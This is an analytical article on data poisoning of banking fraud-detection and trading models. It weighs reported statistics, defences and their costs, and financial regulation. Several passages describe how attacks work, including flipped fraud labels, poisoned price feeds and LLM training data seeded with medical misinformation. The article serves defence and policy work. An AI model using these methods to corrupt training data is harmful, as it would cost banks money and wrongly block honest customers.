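A claim credited to IBM puts average annual losses from data poisoning at $340 million. No known IBM publication contains the figure, and it's unclear whether the average is per bank, per victim or per something else. Calculating it would require knowing how many firms were attacked, which Vectra AI couldn't find. The figure is also implausibly large as a typical loss per bank, because just fifteen banks losing that much would lose $5.1 billion a year, more than all the payment fraud reported in the European Economic Area for 2024.

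Another claim is that contaminating 0.001% of the training data cuts a model's accuracy by 30%. The 0.001% figure may come from a medical experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, but nothing establishes the connection. According to Vectra AI, the researchers replaced that share of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then produced 7.2% more harmful answers than one trained on clean text. When the model was larger and the misinformation covered only vaccines, the increase was 4.8%.

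The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, which is nearly the opposite of the claim. Neither number measures a loss of accuracy.

The claim also doesn't fit the example bank, where 0.001% of the training data is 100 rows. If all 100 were well-placed false fraud labels, they could cause the model to block a segment of about 2,000 payments, which would lower overall accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. A 30-point fall would take three million additional wrong decisions, or 30,000 for each corrupted row. Accuracy could fall that far within one small segment, but that would be a much narrower claim.

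Bloomberg Law is credited with the remark that a few hundred poisoned documents could move billions of dollars in the markets, but no original article has been found. The remark may be a loose extrapolation from the 250-document experiment, which didn't involve trading.

Other figures are more plausible but just as hard to verify. According to Imizi Cyber (2026), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found in 2023 that poisoning 3% of a financial dataset cut a fraud model's accuracy on targeted transactions by over 20 percentage points while overall accuracy stayed stable. That pattern fits the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues. But the passage doesn't give the paper's title or authors, so readers can't check which data or model the researchers used.

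Fictional attacks can also be mistaken for recorded cases. Nexus SecOps' *AI Model Poisoning* is a training exercise with a difficulty rating and a suggested duration of six to eight hours, but it includes enough detail to pass for an incident report. It describes a criminal group that has caused $180 million in fraud at six financial institutions and is now attacking a bank with 2.1 million customers. The bank's web address uses example.com, a domain reserved for examples.

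## Technical defences and their side effects

A bank has reason to protect its training data even if no attack has been confirmed, because a faulty chargeback file or a wave of mistaken disputes can add the same wrong rows as an attack would. But some defences make the model decline more honest customers, some make it miss more fraud, and most take up staff time.

### Training on imitation frauds

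Paladini and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack on the Italian bank's customers. The bank needs a general idea of how such attacks work and a starting dataset that contains none of the attacker's transfers. At each retraining, it then does the following:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Pick real transfers at random and copy them with a new recipient and new connection details, such as the internet address, but the same amount and time.
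3. Run the copies through the model and keep the ones it accepts.
4. Put those copies into the training set in place of the originals, label them as fraud, and train the model again.

The model then has examples of a thief who copies the customer's usual amounts and hours but sends the money to an unfamiliar account from an unfamiliar device. These made up 10% to 50% of the fraud examples, depending on the detector.

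The defence cut the stolen sum by up to 100% when the attacker had limited knowledge. When the bank used XGBoost, an attacker with partial knowledge took between €117,235 and €190,480 without the defence and nothing with it. The active-learning system benefited least. In one setting, the attacker's takings rose by 32% with the defence, from €46,622 to €61,491. This may be chance, since an anomaly detector that brought no consistent benefit sometimes raised and sometimes lowered average losses by similar amounts.

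An attacker with full knowledge, including an exact copy of the model, still escaped detection every time. But because fewer transfers could get past the model, the attacker stole between 24% and 76% less on average, depending on the detector.

The test favours the defence, because the bank's copies vary the same details that the simulated attacker filled in at random. The attacker in Ventura's thesis matched the internet address and recipient to the victim's habits, and so would leave fewer clues. Paladini and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, leaving that for future work.

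One defence, a form of adversarial training from image recognition, trains a model on slightly altered inputs. It made little difference, changing the average theft from the neural network by between −6% and +13%.

### When the extra false positives cost too much

In this defence, the bank deliberately labels near-copies of honest transfers as fraud, so an honest customer who pays someone new from a new phone looks more suspicious. The defence raised false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the model. Poisoning with false fraud labels has much the same effect.

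The bank pays for these false positives all the time, but the defence prevents this kind of theft only when someone attacks. Let $a$ be the chance of an attack in a given period, $S$ the theft that the defence would prevent, $\Delta$ the number of extra false positives, and $c_{FP}$ the cost of each. The defence is worth having if

$$a\,S > \Delta\,c_{FP}.$$

The two-month test period contained about 168,000 legitimate transfers. The next table assumes that an attack is certain and that the attacker knows nothing about the system. It applies the full range of increases to each detector. The last column gives the cost per false positive at which the defence breaks even.

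| Detector | Theft prevented | Extra false positives | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €3,400 | 2,100–13,000 | €0.26–€1.60 |
| Random forest | €51,000 | 1,600–10,100 | €5–€31 |
| Neural network | €153,000 | 1,000–6,400 | €24–€148 |
| XGBoost | €185,000 | 1,100–7,000 | €27–€164 |
| Logistic regression | €194,000 | 1,100–6,800 | €29–€177 |
| Linear SVM | €266,000 | 1,000–6,100 | €44–€270 |

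If a false positive costs €5, the defence loses money with the active-learning system even when an attack is certain. With XGBoost, it pays for itself if such an attack happens at least once every eleven months, or once every five and a half years if the increase in false positives is at the low end of its range.

The case is weaker for card payments, where each fraud is smaller. At the example bank, the same percentage increases would add between 6,700 and 41,300 false positives per period, at a cost of $33,000 to $207,000. All the fraud the bank misses costs it $190,000, so at the upper end the defence would cost more than it could save.

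### Cleaning the labels

Label cleaning looks for wrong labels before the model trains on them. The method that Paudice and colleagues proposed in 2018 finds each row's nearest neighbours, the rows with the most similar features. If a large enough share of those neighbours have the same label, the row gets that label too.

With 20% of the labels flipped, cleaning the labels brought the error back to about its normal level on two datasets and slightly above it on a third. Without an attack, cleaning made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it also changed some correct labels. The method needs a small trusted dataset to choose the number of neighbours.

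In all three datasets, the rarer class made up at least 37% of the rows. Fraud is so rare that the same method could erase most of the fraud labels. Only 14% of the payments that the example bank blocks are fraud, so even a fraud that the model catches probably has mostly legitimate neighbours. In the poisoned segment of ticket sellers, a majority vote among neighbours would remove nearly all of the 1,000 false fraud labels, but also the 20 correct ones.

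A newer method, confident learning, trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags labels that conflict with its confident predictions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared these flags with a review of 40,000 scanned pages, which found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. With default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label found 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels, and 38% to 53% of those flags were correct.

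These results are for images, but results on tabular data are mixed too. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a benchmark in which no method was consistently best. Wrong labels often lay near the boundary between classes, where mistakes are hard to tell from unusual but genuine cases.

A bank can avoid erasing real frauds by sending flagged rows to investigators instead of relabelling them automatically. A well-placed false fraud label costs the example bank about $102, so at $1 per review, checking such flags is worthwhile even if only one in a hundred is right. Scattered errors do much less harm, so reviewing them could easily cost more than it saves.

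### Training many models and letting them vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A row's contents alone determine which part it goes into, so adding or removing a row affects only one model.

This gives a mathematical guarantee for each prediction. If $n_1$ models vote for the winning answer and $n_2$ for the runner-up, an attacker can add or remove at least

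$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

rows without changing the result, apart from a small adjustment for ties. The brackets mean rounding down.

If 80 of 101 models vote to approve a payment and 21 vote to block it, the margin is 59, and adding or removing up to 29 training rows cannot change the decision. A label flip counts as two changes because it removes one row and adds another, so the guarantee covers 14 flips. If the formula that assigns rows to models ignores labels, a flip affects only one model and the guarantee covers 29 flips.

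The guarantee is only that the attack won't change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway. Protecting against even a small attack also requires many models. To withstand the 1,000 false labels in the ticket segment, the example bank would need a margin of 2,000 votes, and therefore at least 2,000 models. Each would learn from at most 5,000 payments, about five of them fraudulent.

Fraud data can also violate the assumption behind the guarantee. If a merchant's past fraud rate is a feature, one false label changes many rows in many parts of the data. Similarly, one false price in trading data can appear in thirty overlapping rows.

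Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested voting on tabular data with up to 21 random forests. They used balanced classes and flipped random labels. These are some of their accuracy figures:

| Dataset and flipped labels | One forest | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|
| Android malware, none | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Android malware, 10% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
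| Android malware, 35% | 76.3% | 96.2% |
| Spam, none | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Spam, 10% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Voting helped a great deal when a third of the labels were wrong. But on the spam data with 10% of the labels flipped, a single forest was still more accurate than the 21 voting forests, because each of the 21 had so little data to learn from. A bank whose data is far less contaminated could lose accuracy every day by using voting to guard against an attack that may never happen.

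Voting can also slow predictions. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, replaced one large image model with 16 smaller ones. Training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying 50,000 images took up to 119 seconds instead of 15. Card payments have to clear in milliseconds, so a bank would probably need to run the models in parallel.

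A more recent method might need fewer models. The original guarantee assumes that a single flip is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model can withstand. On one set of images, their guarantee for the median image covered up to 26.5% more flips with ten models than the original method's did with 1,000. Ten models at the example bank would each have about 1,000 frauds to learn from, so this approach is more promising for fraud detection. However, that result covers only images and an idealised type of neural network.

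### Recording where data came from

For every training row, a bank can record where it came from, who labelled it and when, and which software version prepared it. If 1,000 false fraud labels turn up in one segment, the records may show that they all came from one analyst or one file. The bank can then find and remove everything else from that source.

A signed snapshot is a stored copy of the training set with a digital signature that stops matching if anyone changes a single row. The bank can use it to detect later edits by an employee who doesn't have the signing key, but not labels that were already wrong when the bank signed the snapshot. The bank also has to store every version and sign a new one whenever it makes a legitimate correction.

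Records matter even more for tabular foundation models, newer models that use labelled rows as input when making a prediction instead of training on them. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of these models by replacing one labelled row with an exact copy of the target case that carried the wrong label. In tables of up to 2,400 rows, this reversed 53% of one model's correct predictions and 65% of the other's. Replacing three rows this way reversed almost all of them.

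The attacker can delete the false row afterwards, and the model's overall performance hardly changes. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the rows behind each prediction, which could also deter an insider. The attack worked almost every time on a random forest but rarely on a logistic regression.

A simple check for duplicates of the case in question found every false row. It also flagged 2% of clean cases, which would mean 200,000 false alarms per period at the example bank, or 20 for every fraud. An attacker could evade the check by changing the copy slightly. One of the 30 datasets covered card fraud, but only five of the cases attacked in it were frauds, so these rates may not hold for a bank.

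### Keeping a trusted test set

A trusted test set contains payments whose true outcomes staff have checked. The bank stores it where nobody who works on the live data can change it, and tests every new model on it before release. Wrong labels in the live data can't make a poisoned model look good on this test.

Suppose the example bank divides its traffic into 500 segments and checks 20 legitimate payments from each, at $1 per check. The test costs $10,000. A model that blocks the whole ticket segment would block all 20 of its test payments, while a healthy model would rarely block even one. The test could still miss a damaged group that is spread thinly over many segments.

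Those 10,000 payments can't measure recall, because they contain no fraud. The bank also needs a separate set of confirmed frauds. With 400 of them, the standard error of an 80% recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 2\%,$$

which is small enough to notice a fall to 70%.

The test set goes out of date, so the bank has to keep replacing old cases with newly checked ones. Testing on it also won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the cases contains the trigger.

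### Waiting for labels and limiting each source

A bank can wait before it trains on new payments, to give victims time to report fraud. If reporting delays matched those at Ant International, about 690 of the example bank's 2,000 missed frauds would still have the wrong label after 30 days, but only about 120 after 90 days.

Waiting means using an older model. If it lowered recall by 4.1 percentage points, as never retraining did in the Coinbase replay, the example bank would miss 410 more frauds per period and lose about $39,000. The bank could instead train on confirmed frauds immediately and delay only the undisputed payments. It would then have to adjust for the missing legitimate payments, because the newest data would consist entirely of fraud.

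Wang and Feizi mention a related method in which models trained on different periods vote. A short attack that started recently would affect only some of the models.

A bank can also limit how many labels it accepts from one source. Suppose the ticket segment consists of five merchants and the bank counts at most ten fraud labels from each. An attacker could then add at most 50 labels instead of 1,000, which would raise the segment's observed fraud rate by 0.25 percentage points. But if criminals used 500 stolen cards at one of these merchants, the model would learn from only ten of those frauds. Limits on each analyst or incoming file would do less harm, because real fraud is less likely to be concentrated in one analyst's labels or one file.

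Limiting the number of rows doesn't help against a data vendor whose feed supplies a feature for every payment. The bank could train a second model without that feed and investigate any segment where the two models disagree sharply.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on the influence of each row of training data. It was developed to protect personal data, but Goldblum and colleagues note that it also gives some resistance to poisoning. In the standard definition, changing one row can multiply the probability of any training result by at most $e^b$, where a smaller $b$ means stronger protection. For $k$ rows, the limit is $e^{kb}$. If $b$ is 0.01, ten changed rows can raise a probability by at most about 11%, but the limit for 1,000 rows is a factor of about 22,000, which is no real protection. The method usually works by adding noise during training, which can hide a rare signal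 such as fraud.

### Approving some suspicious payments on purpose

With a **randomised control group**, a bank approves a small random share of the payments its model would block, to learn how many were legitimate.

If the example bank approves 1% of the payments it would otherwise block, about 580 go through per period. Around 80 are frauds, which cost $7,600 at $95 each. The other 500 are legitimate, and approving them saves $2,500 at $5 each. The control group therefore costs about $5,100 per period. In general, if the bank approves a share $r$ of $F$ frauds and $L$ legitimate payments, the cost is

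$$r\,(F\,c_{FN} - L\,c_{FP}).$$

For this money, the bank can estimate its total number of false positives to within about 1,600 either way, with 95% confidence.

The control group would also expose the poisoned ticket segment. Once the model blocks all 20,000 payments there, the bank still approves about 200 at random. The model predicts ten frauds among these, but there are probably none. If the scores were right, the chance of seeing one fraud or none would be about 0.03%.

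The bank can also use the approved payments to correct the model. Each one represents 100 blocked payments, so the bank gives it a weight of 100 when it retrains. Adding these 200 payments, which count as 20,000 after weighting, to the 20,000 old rows would lower the segment's observed fraud rate from 5.1% to about 2.6%, and the bank would stop blocking the whole segment.

That weight also creates a risk, because an unreported fraud in the control group would count as 100 legitimate payments. The bank should therefore check each approved payment with the customer, which would cost about $580 at $1 per check.

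A control group is much more expensive for large transfers. If each fraud cost $2,000, the same 1% would cost about $157,500. The bank could approve a smaller share of large payments and give each one more weight, but it can't learn anything about a type of payment that it always blocks. The bank should bear the losses, since it chose to let these payments through. To find frauds the model misses, it would also have to check a random sample of the payments it normally approves.

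### Going back to an earlier model

A bank that keeps its old models can switch back as soon as it finds a problem. In the ticket example, switching back would end a loss of about $99,400 per period. The older model might miss newer kinds of fraud, but even a 4.1-point fall in recall would cost only about $39,000.

The bank has to choose a model trained before the contamination began, which may mean going back several months if the labels arrived late. It also has to correct the training data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back. Any features built on the wrong labels need correcting too, because the old model also uses them.

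Even when nothing seems wrong, the bank can run an old model alongside the new one, without acting on the old model's scores, and count the payments on which they disagree. After the ticket attack, the bank would see almost 20,000 disagreements in a single segment, without waiting for labels. Slow poisoning might cause little difference between one version and the next, so the comparison should include a much older model. Genuine changes in customers' habits would also cause disagreements, and someone has to investigate them.

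### Defences for trading models

A trading firm can buy the same prices from several vendors and use the middle value. If three vendors report $100, $101 and $130, the firm uses $101. A single corrupt feed cannot push the price outside the range of the other two. Comparing stored prices with a fresh copy from a vendor can also reveal tampering after the prices were stored, and recalculating the labels from verified prices corrects any that were flipped.

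Comparing data feeds from several vendors means paying for extra subscriptions. It also takes staff time to investigate mismatches, because honest vendors sometimes differ in timing or in how they adjust for stock splits. The comparison doesn't catch spoofing, because the fake orders are actually placed in the market and so appear in every feed. It also doesn't help if all the vendors get their data from the same faulty source.

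The firm should also test its models on profit as well as accuracy, since a small fall in accuracy can hide a large loss, as in the earlier example of 100 trades. This test needs verified prices, and profit is a noisy measure. A model that guessed the direction of those trades at random would typically make or lose about $640, so a single bad result is weak evidence of poisoning.

Filtering the training data might make a forecast worse. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested defences for models that predict a number, as a price forecaster does. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

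Position limits cap how much a firm can stake on one stock or one model, so they work even if the firm never discovers the poisoning. If a firm with $1 million puts at most $50,000 into any stock, a 20% fall in one stock costs it at most $10,000. In the example of 100 trades, halving every position would reduce the poisoned model's loss to $120, but it would also reduce the clean model's profit to $670. Limits on single stocks give little protection if a poisoned model is wrong about many stocks at once, so the firm also needs a limit on its total exposure.

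## What financial regulation requires

Few financial rules mention data poisoning, and the binding law that mentions it most clearly excludes fraud detection. Banks and trading firms still have duties that apply to it, because regulators expect them to check their data and test their models regardless of whether an error comes from an attacker or a faulty file.

### Data quality, validation and monitoring

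On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued new guidance on bank models, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 and which had been the main US text on bank models since then. The OCC issued the new guidance to national banks through *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

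The new guidance suggests that developers critically assess the quality and relevance of the data they feed into a model. For validation, it calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Afterwards, they monitor the model and compare its outputs with what actually happened ("outcomes analysis"). The same principles apply to models and data bought from vendors.

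The guidance doesn't mention poisoning, and its main test, outcomes analysis, works only if the recorded outcomes are true. In the poisoned segment of ticket sellers, the recorded labels made blocking every payment look cheaper. A bank could do this analysis exactly as the guidance describes and still approve the poisoned model. The guidance also suggests benchmarking against other models, which would reveal the blocked segment if the bank thought to use a much older model for comparison.

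Three limits on scope matter here:

- The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. KPMG (2026) notes that criticism will follow only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.
- It excludes fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them. A filter like the one Bank of America used on benefit claims would probably fall outside it, however many people it wrongly refused.
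- It excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that asks a general chatbot model to rate headlines can't assume that the guidance covers it, whereas FinBERT, which only sorts text into categories, probably is covered.

The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on AI models, including generative ones, so the last of these limits may change.

The US Treasury's approach is more detailed. On 19 February 2026 it released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which is also non-binding (ZwillGen, *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). The framework contains about 230 control objectives, and its themes include data quality, the origin of data and the risks of relying on vendors (JD Supra, *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*). A firm first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted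 AI, and its answers determine which controls it should consider (Cooley, *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*). A small bank with one fraud model therefore doesn't start with all 230. The framework adapts a general one from NIST, which lists data poisoning among common security concerns.

ZwillGen expects the framework to become a reference point in examinations, audits and contract negotiations, even though no law requires firms to use it. That seems plausible, because a bank that had ignored a published control on the origin of its data would find that awkward to explain after an incident.

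In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which has applied since May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk. Banks should develop models on suitable and representative data, have people independent of the developers validate them, and keep monitoring their performance. None of the principles concerns deliberate corruption of data. The statement applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements, so it excludes many smaller lenders and all non-bank payment companies.

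Singapore's rules have a wider reach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, and they apply to every financial institution and every type of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms have until October 2027 to meet the first part and until October 2028 to meet the second. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first part covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the life of a model. The guidelines' most useful protections against poisoning are data checks, testing and monitoring, which belong to the second part and so aren't due until October 2028.

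Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarises the November 2025 draft, under which firms should use representative, high-quality data, have AI independently reviewed before release, and monitor all the AI they deploy, including AI from other companies. They should also control changes to deployed models and document the development process well enough for someone else to reproduce it. The summary doesn't mention poisoning, but reproducing a model from its stored data would be a good way to detect edits made to the data after training.

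An earlier MAS paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), comes closer to the problem. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*, it describes sub-population tests, simulated attacks and monitoring for drift. The example bank would need a sub-population test to find its blocked ticket sellers, and the test labels would have to be correct. But the paper records what MAS observed in an industry review and doesn't set requirements.

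### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest binding law on poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which it defines as attacks that manipulate the training data. It separately covers inputs designed to fool a finished model and the poisoning of pre-trained components. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Pombal and colleagues saw false positives triple in this kind of feedback loop.

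These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists most of them, includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, but excludes AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

The example bank's card-fraud model isn't high-risk under this entry, even if 1,000 wrong labels make it block 20,000 payments. A model that screens new-account applications only for fraud isn't high-risk either. But a model that scores the same applicants for a loan is high-risk, so the bank has to protect the model's training data against poisoning.

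The difficult cases fall between the two. If the loan model uses the fraud score as a feature, it is still high-risk, so a poisoned fraud score becomes a data quality problem for the loan model, even though the fraud model has no data quality duty of its own. The bank would then have to check how the fraud score is produced. But if an application is rejected at the fraud check before it reaches the loan model, Article 15 doesn't apply, even though the applicant still loses the loan.

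Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list models that predict share prices, so a fund could lose its clients' money through poisoned price data without any breach of Article 15.

The exception gives fraud models less protection against poisoned data than credit-scoring models, even though some of the inputs to fraud models come from criminals. Banks have to update fraud models quickly to protect customers, which would be harder if each new version had to meet the full set of high-risk duties. That is an argument for lighter paperwork, but it doesn't explain the weaker protection.

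The dates matter mainly for credit scoring, because the rules treat a fraud model the same way on either date. The 2024 text applied the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a bank with a credit-scoring model needs to check the amended text for the date that applies.

### Security and suppliers

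The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, payment companies, investment firms and most other financial businesses. It covers their information and communication technology (ICT) in general, whether or not it uses AI, so fraud models are included.

Under DORA, firms must protect the integrity of their data, control who can access it, and test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Firms selected by supervisors must also have specialists imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. Nothing requires these tests to include poisoned training data. A bank could easily add such a test by having the testers try to change 1,000 fraud labels and checking whether anyone notices before the model is next retrained.

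DORA also covers suppliers. Its definition of ICT services includes data services, so a feed of risk scores or market prices can qualify. The firm must keep a register of its contracts for these services and remains responsible for what it outsources. For critical functions, the contracts must give the firm rights to inspect the supplier. An inspection could show who at the supplier can edit the data, but it probably wouldn't show that a particular risk score is wrong.

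Singapore will also hold firms accountable for AI in the services they provide, even when someone else developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services published guidance on how the state's existing cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to AI risks. The guidance adds no new requirements. It lists AI-assisted deception, AI-enhanced attacks, theft of private data and weaknesses at suppliers as risks, but doesn't list poisoning separately. Part 500 still helps against insiders, because it requires firms to limit each user's access to what the job requires and review those permissions at least once a year, but it does nothing about a fraudster who poisons the data by making payments.

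### Would a slow rise in false positives be reportable?

DORA requires firms to report major incidents, and a 2024 delegated regulation sets the thresholds. An incident that affects critical services is major if it meets at least two of these thresholds, or if it involves malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses.

The example bank's blocked ticket segment makes a good test. Treating its dollars as euros, the figures are:

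| Threshold | Blocked ticket segment | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients | At most 19,980 clients | No, unless the bank has fewer than 200,000 clients |
| More than 10% of the usual number of transactions | 0.2% | No |
| Lasts more than 24 hours | At least one whole period | Yes |
| Costs more than €100,000 | €99,400 per period | Early in the second period |

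The bank could reach other thresholds in the regulation sooner. For example, repeated complaints from different customers count as damage to the bank's reputation, and so does media coverage. If the ticket buyers complain, the bank could reach two thresholds within days.

A slow rise takes longer. Suppose poisoning adds 2,000 false positives in the first period, 4,000 in the second, and so on. If each period adds $\Delta$ more than the one before, the total cost after $n$ periods is

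$$c_{FP}\,\Delta\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

At €5 per false positive, this reaches exactly €100,000 after four periods and passes the threshold in the fifth. The bank is then blocking about 17% more payments than normal. If it counts only the €1.10 in lost fees per decline that Wedge and colleagues estimated, it doesn't pass the threshold until the tenth period.

A slow rise in blocked payments can become reportable, but only because the cost threshold is a fixed €100,000. Reaching the transaction threshold would take about a million extra blocked payments in a period, which would be obvious. A smaller bank with the same percentage rise might never reach the cost threshold.

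The first obstacle, before any threshold matters, is the definition of an incident: an unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's systems and harms its data or services. An outsider who breaks in and edits labels clearly causes an incident. If the break-in affects critical services and may lead to data losses, the bank has to report it, however little it costs. The case is less certain when an employee misuses permissions the job requires, because the access was authorised. A fraudster who makes ordinary payments that nobody disputes hasn't compromised security in the usual sense, so a bank could reasonably treat the resulting error as a model problem and not report it.

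A bank must also detect the poisoning before it can report it, and poisoning tends to defeat the detection methods. The first report is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. Late labels and contaminated test data can delay that awareness by months, and the deadlines never begin if the bank mistakes the effects of poisoning for concept drift.

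American thresholds are harder to reach. US banks must tell their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has caused, or is likely to cause, serious disruption, such as a material portion of customers being unable to use the bank's services or a business line facing a material loss. New York's rule gives firms 72 hours and covers, among other things, incidents reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of normal operations. A rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7% would be unlikely to qualify under either rule.

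### Trading rules

EU rules on algorithmic trading concentrate on orders that could disrupt the market. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls that stop erroneous orders. A more detailed regulation, usually called RTS 6, also requires them to test algorithms before release, validate them yearly, and have a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders. The firm's system has to check each order's price, value and volume before sending it. Staff have to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

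The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, works in much the same way. A broker that has direct access to an exchange, or gives its clients access, must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous in size or price. When a hedge fund trades through a broker, its orders go through these checks even though the rule doesn't apply to the fund itself.

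A poisoned model can pass all of these controls. The model that Gallagher and colleagues poisoned lost money by trading Google shares in the wrong direction, and a control on price or size would not normally stop an ordinary order to sell when the right decision was to buy. The limits would cap the loss if the poisoning made the model place very large orders, but they don't help much with a model that makes many small mistakes.

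RTS 6's yearly validation gives the firm a better chance of detecting poisoning if the validation covers profits and stored prices as well as whether the software works. But a model retrained every week could go through about fifty versions between validations. The firm must also test before making a substantial update, but this requirement covers retraining on new prices only if the firm treats that retraining as substantial.

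The EU's market abuse rules and US law punish spoofers, but they don't require the victims to clean the fake orders out of their training data. RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, which could matter if a model learned from fake orders and began to imitate them.

The most important duties for US investment managers come from an older, more general law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which makes an adviser a fiduciary who must act in the client's interest. An SEC rule under the Act also requires written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, reviewed every year. Neither requirement mentions data or models, but the SEC relied on such duties when it fined Two Sigma for leaving known weaknesses around its models unfixed. An adviser might face a similar case if it knew that people outside the research team could edit its price history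 and did nothing about it.

Advisers also have to be honest about problems they discover. AXA Rosenberg committed fraud by hiding an accidental coding error from clients. A fund that discovered poisoned data and blamed the market for the resulting losses would also be committing fraud.

### What wrongly blocked customers can demand

When a fraud model wrongly declines a payment, the customer has few rights. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which a new regulation is due to replace, lets a bank block a card if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. The bank must normally tell the customer why, and must lift the block once those reasons no longer apply. If the bank refuses a payment order, it must notify the customer and, where possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal.

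That last duty is of little use in the ticket segment, because the factual mistakes are in 1,000 labels on other people's payments. The buyer's own details are all accurate, so the buyer has nothing to correct.

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, goes further by restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome. Losing access to an account that receives one's wages is probably significant enough to qualify, while losing a pair of concert tickets probably isn't. The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept the right to contest a significant decision and to have a human review it.

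The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Someone whose genuine purchase was labeled as fraud could use this right if they knew about the label. But correcting one label would barely change the segment's observed fraud rate. The bank would need to correct at least 21 of the 1,000 wrong labels to bring that rate below 5%.

American law mostly lets banks decide whether to decline a purchase. Regulation B requires lenders to explain an "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, but it generally excludes a refusal to authorise a purchase at the point of sale. Under Regulation E, a bank that receives a report of an unauthorised electronic transfer has to investigate promptly, usually within ten business days, or credit the money provisionally if it needs longer. Failures to investigate properly were central to the Bank of America orders. Customers therefore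 have stronger rights when a bank wrongly rejects their fraud report than when it wrongly declines their purchase on suspicion of fraud.

Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer. They must explain the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes, such as a late fee on rent. A false positive can therefore cost the bank money, which gives it a reason to find out why its model flagged the payment. Missed scams are also expensive for banks under the UK's reimbursement rules, which gives them an opposing incentive to flag more payments.

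Rules on handling complaints may be the part of consumer law most useful against poisoning. In the EU and the UK, firms generally have to answer complaints about payments within 15 business days. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also requires firms to look for root causes shared by complaints and consider whether those causes affect other customers. If fifty people complain about the same five ticket sellers, the bank is supposed to investigate the pattern. This check would work even though every fraud label in the bank's records supports the model.

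### What official and industry bodies say about poisoning

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists poisoning among the attacks on AI in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The report describes attackers who put biased or incorrect data into the training set, "gradually undermining model performance over time". That fits the Italian bank simulation, in which thefts went on for two months, but not the ticket segment. There, the damage is complete after one retraining and overall performance hardly changes, so a bank that looks only for gradual decline would miss it.

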